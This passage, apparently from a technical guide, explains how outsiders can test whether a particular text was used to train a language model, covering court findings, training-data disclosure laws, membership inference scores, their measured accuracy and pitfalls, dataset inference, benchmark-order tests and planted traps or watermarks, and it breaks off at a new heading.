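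The court record against Meta connects the books to its models more directly. In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books and added the books it downloaded to Llama's training datasets. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, but Books3 was the only source for those two models that contained the plaintiffs' works. Meta decided to train on LibGen in spring 2023, after releasing Llama 1, and downloaded another collection, Anna's Archive, in early 2024. Meta could therefore have trained different versions of Llama on copies of the same novel from different collections.

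Here too, some copies served other purposes. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a passage in which the plaintiffs argued that Meta had used its first copy of LibGen only to judge whether the books would make good training data. They said it had compared later downloads with publishers' catalogues to see whether licences were still worth pursuing. Chhabria treated these uses as steps towards training, which mattered for the copyright question. For tracing, however, a copy that Meta only compared with a catalogue cannot be the source of Llama's outputs.

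Prompts alone would have revealed much less. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the authors' books, even with prompts designed to draw out memorised text. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests from the model that reproduced text most readily. Meta had trained its models not to reproduce such text, so short outputs were poor evidence that the books were absent from the training data. By contrast, the chatbot's output was central evidence in GEMA v. OpenAI, a German case about song lyrics.

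Court records are among the best evidence available to outsiders, but they cover few companies and become outdated. The 2025 rulings cannot establish what a model released in late 2026 trained on. A judge may also assume a disputed fact to decide a legal point. Alsup, for instance, assumed the authors were right that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, so his order is not independent evidence of memorisation.

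### Disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content when they release a new model in the EU. Models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

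- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets.
- **Pages the developer scraped:** the names of its crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has any, and its type, but not the names of the publishers.
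- **Total size:** for text, one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

If a developer scraped two million domains, its list would contain the 200,000 that supplied the most content. The small site with Marnby's history page would probably not be among them. Even if the site were listed, that wouldn't show that the developer used the history page, because the developer would not have to say which of the site's pages it used. If the page came through a Common Crawl snapshot, the summary would name the snapshot but would not have to list the domain.

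The Commission says that the template does not require details of individual works, and that its AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain missing from the list. That could help the history society, but developers do not have to comply.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries until January 2026 and found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33.3%. Where the summary template asks about public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows the laws on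 personal information. The search ended before the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, so it does not show what the large companies filed after that.

A high score doesn't necessarily make a summary useful for tracing. Bria scored 87% for transparency, partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires little detail about licensed data. Bielik's summary lost points for referring readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets in full.

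California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Developers must disclose who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many data points they contain, and when the developer collected and first used them. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted, licensed, personal or AI-generated material, and how they cleaned the data. The collection dates can rule out pages published after collection ended. But the law doesn't require developers to list works, web addresses or domains, so a developer can comply without giving outsiders enough information to confirm that it used a particular document.

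## Testing whether a single document was in the training data

Disclosure summaries and crawler logs rarely show whether a developer trained on one particular page. Marnby's history society could instead test the model with the text of its page. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the training text, so the model should predict a page from its training data slightly better than a similar page from outside it. Membership tests on single documents are designed to detect this difference.

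The difference is usually small because a pre-training corpus contains billions of documents and the model typically processes each one only once or a few times. Most of what makes a page predictable, such as grammar, common facts and stock phrases, also appears on many other pages.

### Scores computed from log-probabilities

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the passage's log-probability with the sign reversed, divided by its number of tokens:

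loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A loss of zero means the model predicted every token with certainty. The investigator chooses a threshold and classifies every text with a lower loss as part of the training data. Some papers instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

Loss confuses familiar text with easy text. A cookie notice that repeats the same sentence five times has a low loss whether or not that particular notice was in the training data. One correction uses zlib, a common compression program that shortens files by storing repeated strings only once:

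zlib score(x) = loss(x) / size of x in bytes after compression

Suppose a 200-word cookie notice has a loss of 1.0 and compresses to 250 bytes, while 200 words from the Marnby page have a loss of 2.0 and compress to 700 bytes. The cookie notice looks more like a member by loss alone. Dividing loss by compressed size gives zlib scores of 0.0040 for the cookie notice and 0.0029 for the Marnby page, so the Marnby page now looks more like a member. But zlib mostly detects repetition within the passage, so it does little to correct for the low loss of a new paragraph made of clichés.

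*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which ignores the easy tokens. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and training on the text would have made those words less surprising. The score averages only the k% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities, a set written here as S:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

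For example, a model that never trained on a ten-token sentence about the clock might give "Marnby", treated here as one token for simplicity, a log-probability of −6 and "1887" −4. If the other eight tokens add up to −2, the loss is 1.2, and with k at the usual 20%, the Min-K% score is −5. If training raises the two hard tokens to −3 and −2, the loss falls to 0.7 and the Min-K% score rises to −2.5. The score changes by 2.5 and the loss by only 0.5 because the loss also averages in the eight tokens that did not change.

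Min-K% has its own blind spot. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. A variant, Min-K%++, therefore measures each token against its competitors. It subtracts the mean log-probability of all the possible next tokens, μₜ, and divides by their standard deviation, σₜ:

zₜ = [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ] / σₜ

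It then averages the lowest k% of these values.

### Comparing the model with reference models

A text's loss depends both on how hard the text is for any model and on whether this model trained on it. A reference model helps separate the two. The investigator computes the text's loss under the target model and subtracts its loss under the reference model. If the loss is much lower under the target model, that model may have trained on the text. The reference model should have been trained on similar data that does not include the text. This is difficult to arrange because developers who independently collect text from the web end up with much of the same text, as Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

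The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, solves this problem by training the reference models specially. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. For a language model it works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of texts that includes the document in question. Train many reference models with the target's design and training settings, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on the document.
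2. Compute the document's loss under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on the document and another from models that did not.
3. Fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each group.
4. Compute the document's loss under the target model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve:

LiRA(x) = p_in(loss of x under the target) / p_out(loss of x under the target)

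Suppose the reference models that trained on the Marnby page have an average loss of 2.0 on it, the others average 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.05, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the page as if it didn't. An "offline" version of the test takes less compute because it uses only models trained without the document, and it measures how unusually low the target's loss is compared with theirs.

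| Score | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | The log-probability of every token in a text the investigator supplies |
| Min-K%++ | The same, plus the probabilities of all other possible tokens at each position |
| Single reference model | Log-probabilities from the target and from a suitable second model |
| LiRA | Log-probabilities from the target, similar training data, and the money to train dozens of models or more |

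All of these scores therefore need at least grey-box access, and that access must cover text the investigator supplies, such as the history society's page, not just the model's own replies.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually summarise a membership test by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of members the test correctly flags) against the false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. If higher scores suggest membership, and two members score 9 and 5 while two non-members score 6 and 2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives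 1.

AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that produce too many false positives to support an accusation against a company. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report how many training documents a test identifies when its false positive rate is 0.1% or less.

Duan and colleagues tested five scores on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. On models of up to 12 billion parameters, no score had an AUC above 0.6 for any kind of text except computer code, where the zlib score reached 0.717. On Wikipedia, the AUC for the largest model was 0.516 with loss, 0.517 with Min-K% and 0.579 with a single reference model. Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the size of the training data and the single pass through it, and partly to the many phrases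 that non-members share with members.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner way to choose the non-members. Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, along with the shuffled order of its training data. Wang and colleagues tested a copy saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They counted texts the model had already processed as members and texts it had not yet reached as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should not differ in any other way. Six scores, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing.

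The results for Ai2's OLMo 2 are somewhat better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on versions with 1 to 32 billion parameters, after matching members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both the simple zlib score and a method that learns from labelled examples. On pre-training text alone, the best method that doesn't need labelled examples averaged 0.61. Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on Min-K%, averaged 0.56 over all types of text, compared with 0.66 for Min-K%.

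Even 0.61 may overstate how well the test works. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. This avoids calling a text a non-member when the model has learned much of it from copies, but it also selects non-members that are unusually unlike the training data. When Duan and colleagues applied a similar filter with seven-word sequences, the AUC for loss on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666 with the same model and scoring method.

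Shi and colleagues found one kind of text that is much easier to detect. On school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, the more effective methods averaged 0.88, and with worked solutions they averaged 0.90. Ordinary web pages about mathematics gave only 0.57. Repetition does not explain the gap, since the problems with worked solutions appeared in the training data only 1.25 times on average, while the ordinary web pages in the test appeared nine times. A membership test could therefore help someone who suspects that a developer trained on a set of exam questions, but it would probably not help the history society.

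### LiRA on thousands of language models

Scores that take little computation give weak results, but a better test might still succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on a scale that no outside investigator could match. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of text pools drawn from C4. In the main experiment, each model made one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found best for a fixed amount of computation. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number for one of the attacked models improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

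| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA's AUC was better than chance at every size but never reached 0.7. It did not rise or fall steadily with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay roughly level, and they could not fully explain the pattern.

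Repetition made training texts easier to detect. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model after one pass through its training data. It rose to 0.744 when the researchers trained a model of the same design with two passes through half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same. In a separate experiment, ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. A text that a developer repeats on purpose, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3, should therefore be easier to detect.

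Commercial models are much larger than those in this study, and developers train them differently. OLMo-2-32B processed about 6 trillion tokens in pre-training, including repeats, or roughly 190 per parameter. That is about nine times the ratio that Hayes and colleagues used. Their 140-million-parameter model was easiest to attack when trained on about a million texts (AUC 0.753) and harder to attack when trained on many more. Longer training may therefore make single documents harder to detect, but larger models can also retain more. Nobody has run LiRA with this many reference models on a model the size of a current chatbot.

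Average scores also don't show how unstable individual verdicts are. The later version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, reports that many decisions about single texts were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. The same document could look like a member of the training data in one training run and a non-member in another because of chance differences such as the order of the data. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect.

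A successful membership test does not imply that the model can reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly for 50 tokens after being given the first 50. The easiest member to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how well LiRA identified a text and how easily the model could reproduce it. They tested one small model that processed each text once, so there could still be a connection in larger models or for heavily repeated text. But the result does mean that failing to extract a text is poor evidence that it was not in the training data.

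### Why earlier results looked better

Several earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for tests that needed much less computation, but most had compared old texts with new ones. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced a test set called WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from 2023 or later. For a model trained between those dates, the labels are probably correct, but the pages also differ in their subjects, names and vocabulary. A model predicts the text of a page about a new politician less accurately because the name is new, and it would predict an old page more accurately even if that page had never been in its training data.

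Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this fault is by separating members from non-members without querying any language model. On WikiMIA, they looked for dates in each text and guessed that it was a member if none fell in 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. A simple classifier that learned which words were typical of each group identified 94.7%.

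The same problem affected all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined:

- **BookMIA** compares books that GPT-3 had memorised with books first published in 2023 or later. A word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.914, against 0.880 for the best published test. It still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training examples and its test examples, so it was not just recognising authors or their characters' names.
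- **Scientific papers** give away their age through their citations. In one set, guessing that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.
- **Papers only a month apart** still differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a conference template.

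Duan and colleagues measured the effect of dates by keeping the same Pythia model and the same member articles from Wikipedia, but replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched groups can also make a test look worse. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib test by 0.31.

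Removing duplicates can cause a subtler mismatch. Wang and colleagues give the example of a corpus with two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both are in the training portion, but keeps both if they are in the test portion and the researchers check that portion only against the training data. The two portions then differ for a reason unrelated to what the model learned.

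### Newer tests and the same fault

Tests published in 2026 have not clearly overcome these problems. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) reports the best results so far on WikiMIA, with an AUC as high as 0.880. Its score measures how far each token's log-probability falls below that of the model's most likely token, and averages this gap over a few neighbouring tokens. On a set with members and non-members from the same sources, its AUC for the largest Pythia model was 0.586 for Wikipedia, 0.520 for web pages and 0.741 for computer code. Kwak and Kim also tested newer models, including Llama 3.1, but used an updated version of WikiMIA that again separates members from non-members by date. The AUC of 0.841 for Llama 3.1 is therefore weak evidence that the method detects membership.

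Other new methods avoid the difficulty by assuming more access or an easier target. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model, one trained further on a smaller dataset, with the original. This could reveal the data used for fine-tuning, but it requires log-probabilities from both models and does not address the pre-training data. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a model's internal attention values, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Users of closed models cannot see these values.

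Chatbot-written text is another source of false positives. Chatbots generate text by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so their output scores high on any test that treats predictable text as likely training data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*, found that AI-generated text could look even more like training data than real training text did, whether or not the model under test had written it. They propose combining several membership tests with detectors of AI-written text.

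This matters when an investigation starts from something a chatbot said. If the history society tests the chatbot's own sentence about the clock, the loss will almost certainly be low whether or not the page was in the training data. The society should test parts of the page that the chatbot has not produced, and check that nobody used a chatbot to write them.

The society also needs the original wording. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts known to be in the training data. A reference-model test that flagged 10% of real texts from outside the training data flagged fewer than 1% of these altered texts. A random token is more jarring than a typical misprint, but replacing 5% of tokens with words of similar meaning also left most of the texts unflagged. A negative result for a reprint or a corrected edition is therefore only weak evidence that the original was not in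 the training data.

### When only the model's text is available

Most leading closed models don't provide log-probabilities. He, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct them from the model's replies in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Their method, PETAL, gives the model the beginning of a text and compares the next word it writes with the real one. If the text continues with "slow" and the model writes "late", the two words are close in meaning, so "slow" was probably among the likelier choices. The researchers use an open model, whose probabilities they can see, to work out how similarity in meaning relates to probability. They then apply that relationship to the closed model to estimate each token's probability and calculate a loss.

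On WikiMIA, PETAL had an AUC of 0.64, close to the 0.66 for Min-K% with full access to Pythia's probabilities. This suggests that an outsider can recover much of the information in log-probabilities from text alone. The result is much weaker evidence that PETAL detects membership, because a method can also score well on WikiMIA by telling old pages from new ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports strong results on closed GPT-3.5 models from measuring how many word sequences a model's output shares with the real text. One of its main test sets, BookMIA, has the same fault as WikiMIA.

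Shi and colleagues included three methods that need only generated text in their better-matched test of OLMo 2. The methods averaged 0.49, 0.49 and 0.52, so none did much better than guessing. PETAL and the word-sequence method were not among the three. They could do better, but neither has yet been shown to do so on a comparable test of OLMo 2.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests for an entity, such as a person, in the training data instead of a particular document. This may suit a privacy complaint, but it cannot show which page the model learned from, since the same person may appear on many pages.

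### What a positive result is worth

Even a test that does better than guessing can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 articles against a model, and 5% of them really were in the training data. The test catches 20% of members and has a false positive rate of 10%:

- Of the 50 members, it flags 10.
- Of the 950 non-members, it flags 95.
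- Only 10 of the 105 flagged articles are members, or about 9.5%.

The general formula, with b for the share of candidates that are members, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, is:

share of flagged texts that are members = (TPR × b) / [TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

The flag nearly doubles the probability that an article is a member, from 5% to 9.5%, but more than nine in ten flagged articles are still not members. If the false positive rate fell to 1% and the test still caught 20% of members, about 51% of flagged articles would be members. Reaching 95% would require a false positive rate of about 0.055%, which is why Carlini and colleagues concentrate on very low rates. A flag doesn't change the probability at all if the test flags members and non-members at the same rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Pythia, most scores caught between 0.6% and 1.6%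 of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

The newspaper could start with a higher figure than 5% if it had other evidence, such as server logs showing that the company's crawler had fetched most of the articles. Then even a weak test would flag mostly members, but nearly all the evidence that they were members would come from the logs.

To use the formula, an investigator also needs to know the model's false positive rate. Measuring it requires texts that are certainly non-members but otherwise resemble the document under suspicion. For a closed model, the easiest non-members to find are texts written after training ended, but these again differ from the document in date. Suppose the history society sets its threshold so that only 1% of pages written in 2026 count as members. Its own page dates from 2009, and the model may predict most pages from 2009 better than pages about recent events.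 The true false positive rate for pages like the society's could therefore be far above 1%, and the society can't measure it without similar old pages that the developer certainly did not use. An unpublished draft from the same year would be a better comparison, but one or two drafts are too few to estimate a rate. A publisher with thousands of articles and drafts can do better by combining many weak signals in a test of the whole collection.

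## Testing whole collections and planted text

Membership scores that reveal almost nothing about one article can reveal a good deal about thousands. Suppose that training on an article lowers its loss by a tenth of the standard deviation among similar articles. The AUC for single articles is then about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A newspaper can instead compare the average loss of n articles from its archive with the average for n articles that the developer certainly did not use:

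z = (difference between the averages / standard deviation) × √(n / 2)

With 100 articles in each group, z is 0.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 24% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, z is 2.2 and that probability falls to 1.3%. With 10,000, the probability is less than one in a trillion. These probabilities are called p-values, and each is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if the model had never trained on the text.

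Averaging magnifies flaws in the comparison just as much. If the newspaper's comparison articles are newer, and that alone raises their loss by a tenth of a standard deviation, the test gives the same p-values for a model that never trained on the archive. Adding more articles then only makes a false accusation look more certain. For a large collection, the choice of comparison therefore matters more than the choice of score.

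### Why ordinary tests lack a valid comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders cannot get a valid comparison for an ordinary text and a commercial model. Before accusing a developer, an investigator needs to know how often the test would flag this text if the developer had trained on everything except it:

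false positive rate = P(test flags x | model trained on the same data without x)

This formula holds the text fixed and varies the training run, so measuring the rate would mean retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders have neither the data nor the exact procedure, and they could not afford the retraining. Investigators therefore vary the text and keep the one model they can reach, which measures something other than this rate.

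Suppose half of all models that never trained on the Marnby page would still give it a low loss, through accidents of training, but none would give a low loss to other local history pages. If the history society runs its test on 1,000 of those other pages, it will get no flags and report a false positive rate of zero, even though the true rate for the Marnby page is 50%.

Choosing the comparison texts more carefully solves only part of the problem. Texts from after the model's training cutoff differ in date from the texts being tested, which has the effects that Das and colleagues measured. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but few investigations concern texts from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier. The cutoff may also be unreliable, since OpenAI acknowledges that its training data can include some later text.

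Unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates, but a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and publication changes what other people write. To illustrate the second problem, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a far higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would therefore flag the novel as training data even though the model never trained on it.

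In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found a related weakness by experiment. Membership tests frequently flagged non-members that closely resemble members. They note that a company could use these false positives in court to discredit an auditor.

The argument is about whether a test can prove that a model was trained on particular text. A test with an unknown false positive rate can still support the same conclusion as crawler logs or court records, but nobody can say how much it strengthens the evidence.

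### A comparison fixed by a random draw

Zhang and colleagues also describe a way round the problem, which is to make the random choice before publication. The history society could proceed as follows:

1. Write down 1,000 random strings of equal length, such as "kq7vtx02mzpd".
2. Draw one by lot, hide it in the page's code, and keep the other 999 private. Deposit the list and the result of the draw with a third party, so that nobody can suspect the society of choosing the string afterwards.
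3. When a new model appears, compute its loss on all 1,000 strings in the same surroundings and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. Divide the rank of the published string by 1,000.

The p-value is the published string's rank divided by 1,000, so it is 0.001 if the string ranks first and 0.007 if it ranks seventh. Calculating it doesn't require retraining the model. Whatever the model's biases, only one of the 1,000 strings can rank first, and a random draw made independently of the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that string. In general, if the society accuses the developer whenever the published string ranks among the top k of N equally likely strings, its false positive rate is at most k/N.

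The guarantee covers only one test, so if the society tests 50 models that never trained on the page, the chance that the string ranks first for at least one of them is about 5%. A genuine hit shows only that the developer trained on text containing the string. If another site copied the page and its code, the model may have learned the string there.

### Held-out text from the same author

An author who planted nothing may still have drafts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed a test for this situation:

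1. The author collects published passages that the model may have trained on, and unpublished passages of the same kind that nobody else has had access to.
2. An arbiter with access to log-probabilities, such as a court's expert, splits each group in two. For every passage in the first halves, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and the change in loss after adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms.
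3. A linear regression finds the weights for the 52 scores that best separate published passages from unpublished ones.
4. The arbiter applies these weights to the second halves, which gives one number per passage. The regression did not use these passages, so it cannot have fitted their accidental features.
5. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside the groups, gives the p-value.

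The third step is necessary because no single score works on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms worked well for philosophy papers in the Pile but did worse than chance on medical abstracts.

Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀). The result can't be smaller than the largest of the ten p-values, which makes the test conservative. With 1,000 passages from each of the Pile's 20 kinds of text, the test correctly detected all 20 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at a threshold of 0.1, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. It gave no false positives when both groups were non-members. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the 20 kinds of text.

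These results are much better than single-document tests achieve on the same model, but an author is unlikely to have such well-matched groups to compare. The Pile's developers set the non-members aside at random, whereas a novelist rejects a draft for a reason. The regression uses whichever scores separate the two groups, even if those scores only distinguish finished prose from unfinished prose. Wu and Cao (2025) warn in their survey of the field, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that irrelevant differences of this kind can produce a high false positive rate.

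Later methods try to work without log-probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the collection was in the original training data. An outsider can try this only if the company sells fine-tuning. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents another text-only method, which can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

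### The order of questions in a benchmark

Benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to measure what models can do, come with a ready-made comparison. The questions usually sit in one public file, in an order that means nothing. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. They compute the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, then shuffle the questions m times and compute it again for each shuffle:

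p = (number of shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher, p is 0.01. Reaching one in a million this way would take a million shuffles, so the researchers also devised a cheaper version. They cut the file into about 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block they calculate:

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

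A t-test then shows whether s is above zero on average by more than chance would explain.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once (p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

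They then tested publicly available models and found little. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy. With 35 such tests in the same table, chance would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time. The researchers treat the result as borderline.

The test depends on the assumption that the order of the examples is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the question files in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, broke this assumption. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on models with 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one, at a significance threshold of 0.001. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which groups questions about the same paragraph. A model may well assign a higher probability to the file when these questions are kept together, even if it never trained on the file, so the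 XQuAD result needs more support.

The test also misses reworded questions. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) point out in *STAMP Your Content* that a model can learn the order only if the developer trains it on long, unbroken stretches of the file.

### Text planted before publication

Mapmakers have long drawn streets that don't exist so they can tell when a rival has copied their map. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted invented passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into public-domain books, repeating each passage up to 1,000 times within a book. The team building CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then included these books in the model's 3 trillion training tokens. Short and medium-length traps were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable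 with an AUC of 0.748.

This is a lot of added text for a modest signal. A thousand repetitions of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the study. An AUC of 0.748 means that about a quarter of unused traps would score better than the published one. Among 1,000 traps, the published one would on average rank around 250th, for a p-value of 0.25. A publisher would need to combine the results from many books.

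Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, spread the repetitions over a collection instead. They add the same random string to the end of many documents and compare the model's loss on it with the loss on strings they did not use:

z = (loss on the published string − average loss on unused strings) / standard deviation for unused strings

The more negative z is, the stronger the evidence. In small models the researchers trained themselves, longer strings worked better, and marking more than about 200 documents added little.

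To test the method on a large model, they used hashes already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Hashes are random-looking codes that programs compute from files, and people had pasted these ones into Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times scored ten standard deviations below the average.

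Many websites could mark ninety pages, but that number may not apply to current chatbots. BLOOM was trained on roughly 370 billion tokens, far fewer than current models. Wei and colleagues found that a marker becomes harder to detect as the training data grows, though a larger model offsets this. They did not test whether a marker remains detectable after post-training.

Markers must also survive the developer's data cleaning. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that deduplication can accidentally delete repeated traps, and proposes copies that differ slightly from one another. Meeus and colleagues found that more improbable traps were easier to detect (an AUC of about 0.8, against 0.65 for the most predictable ones), but filters that remove strange-looking text may discard them. Wei and colleagues offer a less visible marker that replaces ordinary letters with identical-looking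 ones from other alphabets. Rastogi and colleagues object that such swaps make pages harder for search engines to index.

Their own method, STAMP, hides the marker in the wording. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different secret key for each version. The key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list that change with the preceding words, and the rewriting model slightly favours green words. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others. Later the owner compares the suspect model's perplexity on the public version with its average perplexity on the m private ones:

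d = perplexity(public version) − [perplexity(private₁) + … + perplexity(privateₘ)] / m

A t-test on the values of d for all the documents shows whether the model favours the public wording. The method compares each document only with rewordings of itself, so differences in subject and difficulty largely cancel out.

Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model further on 6.7 billion tokens that contained four rewritten benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Single-document scores did no better than guessing, and Maini and colleagues' method detected at most two of the four. STAMP raised no false alarms on benchmarks the model had not trained on.

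Detecting a text from a single copy is a clear advance on traps that need hundreds of repetitions. However, the model was small, and the benchmarks were in the last data it trained on, which probably made them easier to detect. The owner must also be willing to publish a machine-reworded version of the text, which an exam compiler may accept but a novelist is unlikely to.

### Tests that need only text replies

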